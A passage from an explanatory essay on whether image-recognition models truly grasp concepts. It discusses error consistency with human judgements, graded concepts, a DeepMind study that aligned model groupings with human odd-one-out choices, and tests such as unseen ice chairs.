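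Later networks narrowed the gap without closing it. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with 90 people. Networks trained on at least 14 million images were nearly as accurate as people on distorted and unusual pictures, and two were more accurate. But even the best networks were only about half as consistent with people in their errors as people were with each other.

A low κ is evidence that two systems use different strategies, but it doesn't show that either lacks the concept. A shepherd who recognises sheep by their bleating and a child who recognises them by their fleece would make different mistakes, though both know what sheep are. Nor does a high κ prove that two systems use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different steps. Error consistency is more useful for predicting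 which mistakes will surprise a service's customers. If the service fails on pictures that people find easy, customers can't tell which pictures are risky by looking at them.

### Concepts that come in degrees

People often grasp a concept only in part, whereas all these arguments treat a concept as something that a system either has or lacks. A toddler who calls horses "doggy" knows something about dogs, and most adults can use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from a beech. It may be more accurate to describe how far a system's use of a concept extends as conditions such as viewpoint and material change. If a model recognised 95% of chairs in ordinary photographs, 70% of those seen from below and 20% of those carved from ice, asking whether it "really" had the concept would add little.

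This view fits the evidence that recognition improves gradually as training covers more examples. It also makes a single failure somewhat less significant, since failing to recognise a chair made of ice lowers one score and leaves the others unchanged. Defenders of the argument from failure can reply that a growing collection of shortcuts would also produce a gradual rise in scores. They would want to see an improvement carry over to changes that the new examples didn't include.

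Testers can also measure the degree to which a system has a concept by looking at how it groups things. People who know what foxes, cats and starfish are can usually say which is the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers gave this task to people and vision models. A vision model turns each picture into a point in a many-dimensional space, so the tester can treat the point left over from the closest pair as the odd one out. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, the odd one out was the cake for both people and models. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, it was the starfish for most people but the cat for most models, apparently because of the background colour and texture.

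The researchers then trained models to group pictures more as people do. They had millions of human odd-one-out judgements, but these covered only a few thousand images, too few to retrain a large model without damaging its other skills. They therefore proceeded in three steps:

1. They froze an existing vision model and trained a small extra component on top of it, using the human judgements. This produced a "teacher" model.
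2. The teacher made millions of odd-one-out choices among a million different images.
3. The researchers trained other models, the "students", on the teacher's choices.

In the student models' representations, two dogs moved closer together, and an owl and a truck moved further apart. The student models agreed with people substantially more often, even on new judgements that the team had collected separately. They were also least certain about the choices that took people longest.

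Closer agreement with people is unsurprising after training on human judgements, so the results on other tasks are more relevant to conceptual generalisation. Lampinen and Greff report that the student models were much better at learning a new category from a single image, and more reliable when the type of image changed. If grouping things better helps a model with unfamiliar pictures, the grouping captures something about the concepts and isn't just an imitation of human taste. These are the developers' own results, and they don't show whether any commercial service uses the method.

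The teacher is also relevant to the distinction between competence and performance. Its frozen part learned nothing new, and the added component could only rearrange information that was already there. So the original model had encoded much of what foxes and cats have in common, but the distances between its points depended mainly on other things, such as colour. This case falls between those of the infants and the chimpanzee, because the model had the information but needed training to use it in this way.

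### What evidence would change minds?

A failure is weaker evidence of a missing concept if it disappears when a tester removes noise, enlarges the object or rewords the question, without giving the model new examples. Success on a kind of instance absent from the training data would be stronger evidence that the model has the concept. Researchers could remove every picture of furniture made of ice or glass from an open training collection, train a model on the rest and show it an ice chair. They would also have to show it ice blocks and ice tables, so that the model couldn't pass by answering "chair" to any piece of carved ice. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment with sketches is a partial version of this test, because CLIP still had other sketches to learn from.

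Someone who credits a system with the concept should reconsider if its failures persist despite every kind of help that doesn't teach it anything new. They should also reconsider if a cue that usually accompanies the object can produce the label without it, as when a service finds sheep in an empty field, or if training on one new form of the object barely helps with the next, as with AlexNet and the school buses. AlexNet is an old network that trained on unusual views of only one bus, so that result has limited weight. If a 2026 model trained the same way on hundreds of buses still couldn't recognise a new one from below, the failure would be hard to explain as merely a problem of performance.

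Outsiders can gather only some of this evidence about commercial services. They can crop, clean and enlarge pictures, test the service on pictures of empty fields, and compare its mistakes with people's. But they can't find out whether a model that correctly labels a chair made of ice had already seen one in training, unless the company lets someone search its training images.
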